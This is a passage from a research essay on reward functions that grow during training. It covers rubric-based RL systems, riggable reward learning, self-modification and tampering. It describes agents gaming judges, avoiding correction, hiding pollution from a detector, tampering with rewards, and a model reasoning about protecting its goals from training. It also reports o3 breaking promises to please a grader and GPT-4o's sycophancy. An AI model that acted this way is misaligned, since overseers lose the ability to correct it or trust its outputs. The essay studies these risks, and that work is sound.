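| RARE, negative replacements | 75.80 |
| RLER, adapted to scripts | 70.37 |

Replacement criteria about flaws were the best at separating scripts that had previously tied, doing so in 78.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for those about good qualities. Tian and colleagues also point out that a criterion about a flaw directs learning towards a specific defect without specifying how to fix it.

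GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacements and marked the final test, which could have favoured RARE. But Claude Sonnet 5, a model from another company, also preferred the scripts from RARE's negative variant to those from the fixed rubrics. So did five doctoral students, who compared 60 pairs without knowing which method had produced each script. A majority of them chose the RARE script in 38 pairs and the other in 13, and nine pairs had no clear winner. The advantage was much smaller on general writing tasks. On WritingBench, for example, RARE raised the score from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10.

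RARE has the same blind spot. If none of the eight scripts contains a flaw, all eight get full marks on the criterion against it, and that criterion becomes eligible for replacement. Tian and colleagues sampled new scripts for 940 of the replacements to check whether the model still met the replaced criteria. At the end of the first pass through the training data, 86.6% of the new scripts fully satisfied them, and at the end of training 90.4% did. At that final check, about a third of the groups of eight contained at least one script that did not.

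These failures don't prove that the model had forgotten anything. If 10% of its scripts had failed a criterion throughout training, all eight scripts in a group would still pass 43% of the time, and RARE would treat the criterion as finished. Larger groups reduce this error. When Tian and colleagues looked at only four of the eight scores, 13.2% of the criteria that appeared fully satisfied were not satisfied by all eight scripts. With six scores, the figure was 4.7%.

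### Why adding criteria can hurt

The adapted version of RLER did worse than the fixed rubrics, although it kept all the original criteria and only added to them. The clearest loss was in covering what the request asked for. On scripts for 2D animation, the model trained with RLER scored 83.76 on this measure, below both the model trained with fixed rubrics (97.47) and the untrained model (86.50).

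A likely reason is that the added criteria dilute the original ones. Suppose a rubric has six criteria worth one point each. Script A meets all six, while script B ignores part of the request and meets five, so A wins by 6 to 5. If three criteria about style are then added, and A meets one while B meets all three, B wins by 8 to 7 and GRPO makes scripts like B more likely. Each original criterion is still worth one point, but its share of the total has fallen from a sixth to a ninth. The adapted RLER could score up to ten added criteria alongside the original three to eight.

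RARE limits this problem by keeping the number of criteria and their maximum points constant. With negative replacements, its coverage score on 2D animation was 100. Tian and colleagues did not test dilution separately, so other differences between the methods may also have contributed. They also adapted RLER themselves, for a task without the searches that give it much of its information. The result is a reason for caution about adding criteria, but it doesn't contradict the gains Shao and colleagues found on research questions.

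Another comparison also suggests that those gains depend on how the method is set up. Guan and colleagues had a separate, untrained Qwen model write new criteria throughout training. Across five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science, the average score was 53.19, compared with 52.90 for fixed rubrics. With larger models, the averages were 59.07 and 59.05. The quality of the model that writes the criteria matters, since the score on one medical benchmark rose by another 2.7 points when GPT-4.1 wrote them instead.

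Some new criteria are invalid. Guan and colleagues had people with experience of medical rubrics examine the criteria that their system, EvoRubric, had collected by the end of training. When no model checked the criteria during training, 75 of the 192 (39%) were invalid, up from 12% after the first pass through the data. Some contained factual errors, and others rewarded length or a style that nobody had asked for. The model trained this way scored 47.81 on a Chinese medical benchmark, down from 49.25 before training, although it improved on another benchmark. When a model did check the criteria, only 8 of 157 (5%) were invalid at the end, up from about 1%.

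Even when a criterion is valid, the judge applying it can make mistakes, and a model in training may learn to exploit them. A method called Rubric Dropout addresses this problem.

### Other rules for keeping and discarding

In EvoRubric, unlike in RLER, the model being trained writes the criteria. It writes eight answers to a question, then four sets of criteria for judging them. A frozen copy of the initial model removes invalid criteria, and a separate frozen model scores the answers. In its criterion-writing role, the model earns reward for criteria that pass the check, distinguish between the answers, and agree with the rankings that the other sets produce.

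Only the set that agrees best with the others can add criteria to that question's pool, which holds at most ten. EvoRubric removes criteria that every answer satisfies and, if it needs more room, deletes the oldest. Age is a poor measure of value, since an old criterion about a dangerous error may matter more than a new one about tone. Even so, EvoRubric outperformed fixed rubrics, averaging 56.28 against 52.90. The sets can agree and still be wrong, because the same model writes all four and could make the same mistake in each.

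*EvoRubrics*, in the plural, is a separate system by Ding and colleagues. It writes a new set of criteria at each step, so it needs no rule for deleting old ones. It rewards the criterion writer for spreading out the scores and for covering different subjects. These two rewards alone could favour irrelevant criteria, such as whether an answer mentions an even number of medicines. The system therefore adds a reward for similarity to a rubric written in advance, and another if answers revised according to the new criteria score better on that rubric.

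Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERPO*, are slower to delete. For each question, SERPO stores past answers in three archives labelled good, normal and bad. It then gives each criterion a usefulness score:

$$d = 4\,\text{Var}(z) \times \max\left(0, \frac{C - D}{P}\right)$$

Here $z$ is the criterion's score for each archived answer, and $P$ is the number of comparisons between answers from different archives. $C$ counts the comparisons in which the better answer scores higher, and $D$ counts those in which it scores lower. If one good, one normal and one bad answer score 1, 0.5 and 0, the usefulness is 0.67. If the scores are reversed, the usefulness is 0. SERPO deletes a criterion only after it has been among the least useful for three rounds in a row.

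The archives partly reduce the blind spot. If an archived answer recommended freezing insulin, scores on the criterion against freezing still vary somewhat, even if no current answer contains that mistake. This protection ends when newer answers replace the old one in the archive, and it doesn't cover harmful mistakes that have never appeared in an answer.

SERPO also favors new criteria that agree with its current rubric, because it uses that rubric to determine which answers are good. Suppose the best-scoring answers all praise themselves and the worst do not. A new criterion against self-praise would reverse the archived order and get a usefulness of zero, even though it would be the criterion the rubric most needed.

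When the rewards in a group are very similar, RACE, the system of Chen and colleagues, first checks whether the answers are similar too. If they are nearly identical in both wording and meaning, no rubric could do much to separate them, so RACE leaves them out of the update. If the answers vary, RACE attributes the similar rewards to the rubric and stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When too many groups have high and nearly equal rewards for long enough, RACE stops training the model on answers and trains it to write criteria that separate the stored pairs.

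RACE uses numerical thresholds and adjusts them during training, but they apply to the spread of rewards, not to surprise. It averaged 73.0 over eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the best system that alternated on a fixed schedule. About a quarter of RACE's groups still had identical rewards.

When the old rubric gave every answer the same score, RACE uses a fixed tie-breaking rule to decide which of the two stored answers counts as better. The criterion writer then earns reward for widening the score gap in that answer's favor, so RACE could learn to write criteria that justify an arbitrary choice.

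### How close this comes to Bailey's proposal

RLER and OnlineRubrics add reward terms automatically while the model keeps learning, which is the central requirement of dynamic reward function expansion. They also handle most of the steps that the forager needed. A language model detects a difference, judges whether it is good or bad, and writes the feature as a sentence. RLER's variance filter serves as a crude review. RARE is a borderline case because it introduces features that nobody defined in advance, but each one replaces another, so the number of terms never grows.

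The new terms are much narrower than those Bailey had in mind. Most apply to a single question, so a penalty for Python code in a survey paper has no effect when the model answers a question about insulin. Bailey's forager would apply its vitamin term in every situation. One version of RARE comes closer to this by revising a rubric shared by all requests for the same type of video. It scored 73.89, compared with 72.81 for a fixed shared rubric.

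The trigger for adding a criterion is also different. Bailey suggested a threshold of surprise, which could in principle detect something new even if it appeared in every observation, whereas these systems depend on differences within a group. If all eight answers develop the same new fault, comparing them with each other won't reveal it. OnlineRubrics can still find the fault by comparing the current model with its starting version, provided the starting version did not already have it.

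In most of these systems, a separate model writes the criteria, so the agent doesn't expand its own reward function. People design the pipeline and choose the instructions, the judge, the size of the pool and the rule for deleting criteria. EvoRubric comes closest to an agent that writes its own reward terms, since the same network produces the answers and the criteria, but its initial rubric, validity check and scoring model stay fixed.

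Judging good from bad also relies on knowledge that the forager lacks. A language model can recognise that freezing insulin is a mistake because people have written about it, and RLER can look up facts that its criterion writer doesn't know. Nobody has written about the forager's unknown object. A language model could compare eight descriptions of what happened when the forager touched it and write a clear criterion for or against touching it again, but it would still need evidence of whether the object had benefited the forager.

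## How an agent can steer the growth of its own objective

If an agent's experience determines which reward terms the system adds, and its actions determine its experience, then the agent has some influence over its own reward function. For example, a forager that never touches a vitamin will never get a reward term for vitamins. An agent that plans ahead could exploit this influence.

### A surprise worth provoking

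Suppose the forager finds that striking a hollow log makes a sound its world model can't predict. The sound neither helps nor harms it. After three separate encounters, a carelessly designed system adds a term that gives a reward of 0.5 each time the forager hears the sound. If the forager ignores the log, it will get a reward of 10 from food and offspring over the rest of its life. Striking the log would reduce that to 8, but the forager could make 40 sounds, for an additional reward of 20.

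The best choice depends on which reward function the forager uses to score its future. Striking the log is worth 8 + 20 = 28 under the function the forager will have later, compared with 10 for ignoring it. Striking the log is worth only 8 under the current function, which gives no reward for the sounds.

Scoring by the present function keeps the forager away from the log, but it also gives the forager a reason to resist good additions. Suppose its usual route pollutes the pond, and the designer would add a penalty as soon as the detector registered the dirty water. The forager would then take a longer route and earn 7 from food and offspring instead of 10. If it foresees this, it should be willing to give up to 3 to keep the detector from registering the dirty water. A forager that scores by its later function would do the same, because it would also earn only 7 after the penalty was added.

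A short horizon weakens these incentives. At the Ents' discount factor of 0.99 per step, the gain of 20 must arrive within about 229 steps, or 4.6 seconds, to outweigh an immediate loss of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9999, it would still be worth about 19.5 after that delay. The longer horizon that makes a vitamin term unnecessary also makes the log more tempting, so Bailey's check for reward hacking is weak evidence about agents that look further ahead.

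### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that maximise a reward function while still learning it. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its objective. A child that wants to be a banker gets a reward of 10 for becoming one, while a child that wants to be a doctor gets a reward of only 1 for becoming one.

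If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its objective by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. Let $\bar R_h$ be the average of the reward functions the process might settle on after a life history $h$, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\bar R_h$$

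is the same for every policy $\pi$, from any point in the agent's life. An unriggable agent can still learn, and what it learns can still surprise it, but it can't expect its actions to push the result in a particular direction.

Uninfluenceable learning meets a stricter condition. The right reward function $R$ must depend only on which environment $\mu$ the agent is in, and the agent's experience can only reveal which one that is:

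$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

The child's learning is uninfluenceable if its parents always agree, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the learning is unriggable, because both parents are equally likely to say "banker". But it is not uninfluenceable, because when the parents disagree, no fact about the world determines which career is right, and the answer depends on which parent the child asks.

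The difference between the two conditions can matter a great deal. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent should still swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

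Riggable learning can lead to even stranger choices. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever career the child ends up wanting. The child should still ask her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 it gets from asking its father. But if the child had already settled on either career, it would get more reward by asking the father and avoiding the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does this, and that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy does. They also prove that any unriggable process has the same average results as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough.

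One experiment trained agents in a small grid world to find either money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. An agent that had asked nobody gave each career a weight of one half, so it could take the money and receive a reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 under its own objective. It learned never to ask, just as the forager avoids the pond. By the parents' standard, it earned −0.1, while an agent that went straight for the stethoscope earned 0.9.

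By the same definition, Bailey's proposal is riggable even if the system judges every phenomenon correctly. Suppose an unfamiliar object has a 30% chance of being a vitamin, and the system adds a vitamin term only after the forager has tried one. The forager then has a 30% chance of acquiring the term if it tries the object and no chance if it doesn't. To remove this difference, the forager would have to give an untested object 30% of the vitamin's reward before anyone had written the term, and do the same for every other phenomenon it might meet. It would therefore need a list of possible phenomena, which expansion is supposed to make unnecessary.

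### Three ways to plan for a changed objective

Armstrong and colleagues' agents influence what they learn. Some agents could also rewrite their objective directly, and Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, analyse what they would do with that power. They assume that an agent can replace its utility function at any step. What it does then depends on how it scores the future:

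$$V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,u_{t+k+1}(h_{t+k}) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{present}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,u_t(h_{t+k})$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility function at step $t$, $h_{t+k}$ is the history up to step $t+k$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The left side scores each step with the utility function the agent has at that step, while the right side scores every step with the agent's present function.

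| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects its later actions to follow | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its later functions | Either its present or its later policy | Makes its objective trivial |
| Ignorant | Its present function | Its present policy | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present function | Whatever policy it will have by then | Resists correction |

The hedonistic agent does best by adopting a function that gives the maximum utility of 1 in every situation. With a discount factor of 0.99, its total discounted utility is then 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, the maximum possible. The paper's example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1. The program then has no reason to play well, although it may have a reason to stop people from restoring the old function.

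A realistic agent would leave the bug alone, because a later self that was satisfied with any move would win fewer games. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt, Filan and colleagues extend the result to realistic agents that break ties arbitrarily. They prove that after any modification it makes, such an agent still acts just as well, judged by its original utility function.

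An ignorant agent assigns the same value to an action whether or not the action also modifies the agent. In the log example, an ignorant forager scores striking the log at 8 and ignores it. If striking the log didn't lower the forager's score, it would be indifferent between striking the log and not, and could acquire the useless term by accident. It would also do nothing to prevent the pond penalty, because it expects to keep walking its current route whatever the designer adds.

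The realistic agent is the safest of the three if its first utility function is right. The 2016 paper describes three problems for an agent whose function is supposed to grow. The agent will resist a designer who wants to correct the function. If it learns by changing the function, it will prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility, even though a forager discovers vitamins by exploring.

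These theorems also assume that an agent knows exactly what each modification will do. A forager that investigates an unknown object doesn't know which reward term it will add as a result, so even a realistic forager could end up with a term it would have avoided had it known.

### When influence becomes tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when an agent has an incentive to interfere with its rewards, and distinguishes two kinds of interference. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself, by editing its code or by manipulating the feedback that updates it. It can also tamper with the function's inputs, as a self-driving car would if it exploited a GPS bug to appear to have arrived.

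They illustrate the first kind with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward function gives each a coefficient of +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds, but the function starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent passes the user, both coefficients change to the right values. Each coefficient also has its own square, and its sign flips when the agent stands there.

| How the agent plans | What it does |
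|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Sets both coefficients to +1 and collects everything |
| Uses its present function and foresees how a change would alter its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores that effect | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's wishes as a fact to learn | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |

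The third agent plans like the ignorant agent of 2016. In the earlier paper, this indifference is a weakness because the agent could damage itself without caring, but here it is useful because the agent has no incentive to prevent a correction. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

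Tampering is harder to define when a reward function is supposed to grow. Under one definition, an agent tampers with its reward function if it breaks the conditions under which the user expected that function to match the intended one. A forager that picks up a vitamin changes its future reward function, as the designer intended. A forager that strikes a log three times to obtain a reward term does something physically similar. To distinguish the two, the designer would have to specify in advance which ways of causing a surprise are legitimate, without knowing what the surprises will be.

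An agent could also manipulate the detector. In a second grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the reward function counts them as real. A forager with a surprise detector could shake its camera or cover it with mud, which would produce large prediction errors without any new phenomenon in the world. As one remedy, the paper considers calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. A forager that has covered its own camera can still represent the plants behind the mud, so its reward need not change. But this works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly, which is difficult if they concern something nobody has written a feature for.

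### Do trained agents pursue reward at all?

Most of these arguments concern agents that plan for reward or utility. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents. When an action leads to a high reward, training strengthens whatever computation produced the action. The resulting policy need not represent reward at all, let alone have it as a goal.

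Some agents have clearly learned something other than what their reward measured. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) points to a well-known game-playing boat that went round in circles collecting reward, which its designers hadn't intended, but the boat had no concept of reward. On Turner's view, a forager trained with a food reward may just want to eat plants, in which case it would have no reason to strike a log for the sake of a future reward term.

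One reply is that some agents, such as the robot at the fence and the simulated warship, plan with an explicit objective. The reward function is part of such an agent's decision procedure, and a designer must choose whether the agent plans with its present function or the later one.

An agent can also learn to steer its objective by trial and error, without any desire for reward. Suppose 100 foragers share a policy and some of them strike logs by chance. Those foragers acquire the new term and start to receive more reward, and training gives part of the credit to the strikes if they were recent enough. After many such episodes with different objects, the policy could acquire a habit of making surprising things happen, even if no forager understands why this increases reward. A single forager that acquires only one term in its life is much less likely to learn this habit.

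A third reply concerns capable language models, which may already have a concept of the system that grades them. A strategy such as "work out what the grader rewards and do that" can earn reward in many different tasks, while a habit such as running to the right helps in only a few. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model of this effect. In the model, enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end of training, however unlikely it is at the start. The boundary between cases where it dominates and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

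Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A growing reward function might add to this pressure, though this is an extrapolation. Each new term changes what earns reward, so a policy that kept track of the current terms could do better than one with fixed habits. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cautions that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that training could favour, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise.

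### Measuring reward-seeking in language models

It is difficult to tell whether a model seeks reward, because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to help its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. Højmark and colleagues separate the two by changing what a model believes:

1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
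2. Train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

If the copies follow the grader's preference in both cases, the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test, so the researchers don't state it there. They include the opposing authority because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. To check the method, they applied it to three models, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, users or leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

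They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

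The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. The large change came when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, also rose during training, while preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate open model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

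This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks earns reward, at least in the tasks Højmark and colleagues tried. But it may not happen in every training run. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

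To steer its own objective, a model would also have to consider how its present actions affect its later training. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about this without being asked. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Similarly, *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* notes evidence that models sometimes take future versions into account, and that some describe them as their future selves. This behavior is closer to that of the realistic agent, which protects its objective, than to that of the hedonistic agent, which trades its objective for something easier.

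Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, gave a small model much more direct control. After each answer, Qwen3.5-2B chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria to follow. Training rewarded the rating itself only for being a valid number, so it didn't directly favour high ratings. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, using two versions of the rating question and keeping the prompts and their order the same within each version. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, and one announced that its own draft deserved full marks. A model that sets its own reward can therefore drift in very different directions, even without a plan to do so. Zhong describes the work as a toy project, and a 2-billion-parameter model may drift unusually easily.

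None of these studies tested a reward function that expands itself. Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs about a grader, and Zhong's model chose a number for each answer but never defined a new reward term. The studies provide evidence for some of what steering requires, but nobody has yet shown an agent provoking a surprise to gain a reward term.

### Taking the decision out of the agent's hands

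A designer can make additions to the reward function depend only on facts that the agent can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that must maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. This agent can write its own message. If it must instead maximise what would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing its own message.

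For the forager, the rule could be to use only the terms the system would have added if the forager had followed a fixed default route. The default route doesn't include striking logs, so the forager would have no term for the sound, and striking the log would be worth 8 instead of 28. If the default route passes the pond, the pond penalty applies even if the forager tries to avoid the detector.

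The drawback is that the forager may ignore real discoveries. If a vitamin grows away from the default route, the system would never have added a reward term for it there, so the forager gets no such term even after finding the vitamin. The forager also has to predict what would have happened on a route it didn't take. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues think an agent can learn to do this if the causes involved are stable and learnable, but a phenomenon that nobody has defined is the hardest kind to predict. A second forager could walk the default route and report what it found, provided the first couldn't interfere with it.

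Alternatively, the agent could treat the designer's wishes as an unknown fact and every correction as evidence about them. Someone must then specify how the designer's feedback relates to those wishes, and if that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. The agent also has an incentive to gather more information, and the 2019 paper warns that it could forcefully interrogate the user to get it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants to rule out rigging must decide a great deal in advance.

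The other approach is to judge each addition by the objective that preceded it. The system estimates how much the forager would earn from its existing terms with and without the proposed one, and accepts the proposal only if the total rises. With invented numbers for the vitamin, the three cases come out like this:

| Proposed term | Old objective without it | Old objective with it | Result | What the designer wants |
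|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for vitamins | 10 | 13 | Accepted | Accept |
| Reward for log sounds | 10 | 8 | Rejected | Reject |
| Penalty for polluting the pond | 10 | 7 | Rejected | Accept |

This test accepts a new term only if it helps the forager achieve what it already values. It therefore works for the vitamin term but blocks the pond penalty, which would give the forager something new to value, even though expansion is most needed there. The estimates must also come from a source other than the forager's own reports, or the forager could influence the estimates too.

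A designer can allow the pond penalty to be added by combining present-function planning with indifference to future changes, as in the agent that didn't avoid the user. The forager then has no reason to cause or prevent the addition of a term. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that this works if reward depends only on the state of the world and the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. But an indifferent forager won't protect its objective from a faulty detector or prepare for additions it could have foreseen. Someone else must decide which terms to accept, and a person who approves them will see only the phenomena that the forager happens to reveal.

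## Errors that accumulate, and how to review and reverse additions

A growing reward function can go wrong even if the agent never tries to influence it. Each new term may look harmless when the system adds it, and the damage may appear only after many additions or long training.

### Dilution

Suppose the forager's original terms yield a reward of 10 a day and each addition yields 0.5. After $n$ additions, the added share of the total is

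$$\frac{0.5n}{10 + 0.5n}$$

One addition supplies about 5% of the reward, five supply 20%, and twenty supply half. A reviewer who looks at each proposal separately sees only small changes and could approve all twenty. The warning sign is a total reward that rises while the reward from the original terms falls.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that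 the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls part of this an early assessment and gives no figures for each signal's share of the reward, so dilution of the main signal is a likely explanation but not an established one.

Anchor terms are only a partial defence. After twenty additions, a bite still subtracts 0.3 from the forager's reward, but the forager now collects twice as much reward in a day, so the penalty is proportionally half as large. Anchors also have a drawback. Bailey avoided permanent objectives set by the modeller because they would direct the agents' behaviour and might not suit new conditions.

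A cap on the added share limits dilution directly. If additions may supply at most 20% of the total reward, they can earn 2.5 a day alongside the original 10. If twenty additions would otherwise earn 10, the system must multiply their coefficients by 0.25. It must recalculate this factor regularly, since the forager will learn to earn more from the new terms. If the forager neglects food and its original reward drops to 4, the allowance for additions falls to 1, which pushes the forager back towards eating.

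A cap based on earned reward can miss the effect of penalties, however. A successful pond penalty subtracts almost nothing from the forager's reward, because the forager avoids the pond. But the detour may reduce its food and offspring reward from 10 to 7. The designer should therefore also compare the reward from the original terms before and after each addition, and decide whether the loss is acceptable.

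Expiry dates limit the number of active terms. If the system adds one term a day and each expires after five days, at most five additions are active at once. A term can be renewed if fresh evidence supports it. Renewal works well for rewards, but an effective penalty prevents the offences that would serve as evidence for keeping it. When such a penalty expires, the system should refer it to a reviewer instead of deleting it.

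### Bad admissions

Suppose 5% of the terms that a system accepts are harmful, and its mistakes are independent. The probability of at least one harmful term among twenty is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

To reduce this to 5%, the system could accept only about one harmful term in 390. That would be hard to achieve when the phenomena it handles are new.

A trial can catch some mistakes before they do harm. During the trial, the system calculates the new term's value but leaves it out of the training reward. The designer can then see how often the feature occurs and whether high scores coincide with good outcomes. If the trial rejects four out of five harmful terms and no good ones, the chance that at least one of the next twenty accepted terms is harmful falls from 64% to about 19%.

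Such a trial can miss exploits, because the policy has not yet learned to pursue the term. A forager that earns nothing for picking up coins has no reason to keep dropping them and picking them up again. It might make three sensible pick-ups a day during the trial, then 25 a second after training on a pick-up term. A second trial should train a copy of the policy on the new term, in a simulator if possible, and compare it with a copy trained without the term.

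The comparison needs a held-out measure of success that neither the reward function nor the process that writes new terms uses. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o fell short. Its small-scale user trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had just added those ratings to the reward. Users in the trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It has since added such a test and committed to letting qualitative concerns block a launch even when the quantitative results look good.

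A held-out measure also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because some useless terms will pass by luck, as probably happened with the coefficients in Metoyer's search. The designer should therefore confirm any gains on a second set of tests not used to choose terms.

### Exploited terms

A term that passes its trials may still fail after long training, as the policy learns to score well on it without doing what the designer wanted. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this in language models trained on medical and science rubrics, which averaged about 30 criteria per question. GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive judge model, supplied the rewards. Every 20 training steps, it and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the trained model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much and was not used in training.

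For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the medical rubrics, the training judge's score and the stronger judge's score both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

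If the training judge's scores were too high by a constant amount, the two curves would still move together, so a constant error cannot explain their divergence. The stronger judge could have made more mistakes as the model's answers changed, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. Every science answer at that stage reached the length limit.

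Their remedy is to drop a random selection of criteria at each training step. For a question with $K$ criteria, the reward for answer $y$ becomes

$$\tilde R(y) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k w_k s_k(y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $s_k(y)$ is 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 otherwise, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion is used in this step and 0 if it is dropped. At least three criteria always remain. The same criteria apply to all answers to a question, so their rewards are comparable. Final tests use the full rubric.

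Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points because of a single criterion worth 4, while another leads by 4 because of four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, both answers lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer's lead and 1 for the second's. The reward for broad improvement is more consistent than the reward for a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition about why dropout helps and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

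The table gives average percentages for the 8-billion-parameter model over steps 400 to 600. "Overclaimed" criteria are those the training judge accepted but the stronger judge rejected.

| Criteria dropped | Medical: stronger judge's score | Medical: overclaimed | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.9 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
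| About 50% | 30.1 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout had little effect on the best score each model reached and mainly slowed the later decline. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria lowered the average to 27.7, below the result without dropout. Almost every figure comes from a single training run, so the one- and two-point medical differences are less convincing than the science ones.

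Near-duplicate terms weaken the method, and a reward function that grows automatically is likely to accumulate them. If three criteria describe the same behaviour and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the subject and model size.

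They also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the current answers. The medical average fell to 27.0 and overclaiming rose to 42.2%, both worse than with the fixed rubric, possibly because the criteria on which answers differ most include those the model is just learning to exploit. RLER's variance filter favours similar criteria, but RLER also writes new ones, so the result may not apply to RLER.

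For the forager, the designer should exempt anchor terms from dropout. Yang and colleagues mention this as a possible extension but did not test it. If a vitamin term drops out half the time while the anchors stay, its average weight relative to them halves, so the designer would need to double its coefficient on the steps when it is present.

### Terms that lose their meaning

A term can also fail because the agent learns more about the world. Suppose the vitamin feature relies on a category in the forager's world model, "small round object of type 7". The forager later learns that type 7 contains two kinds of berry, only one of which supplies energy, and replaces the category with two new ones. The reward term now refers to a category that is no longer in the world model.

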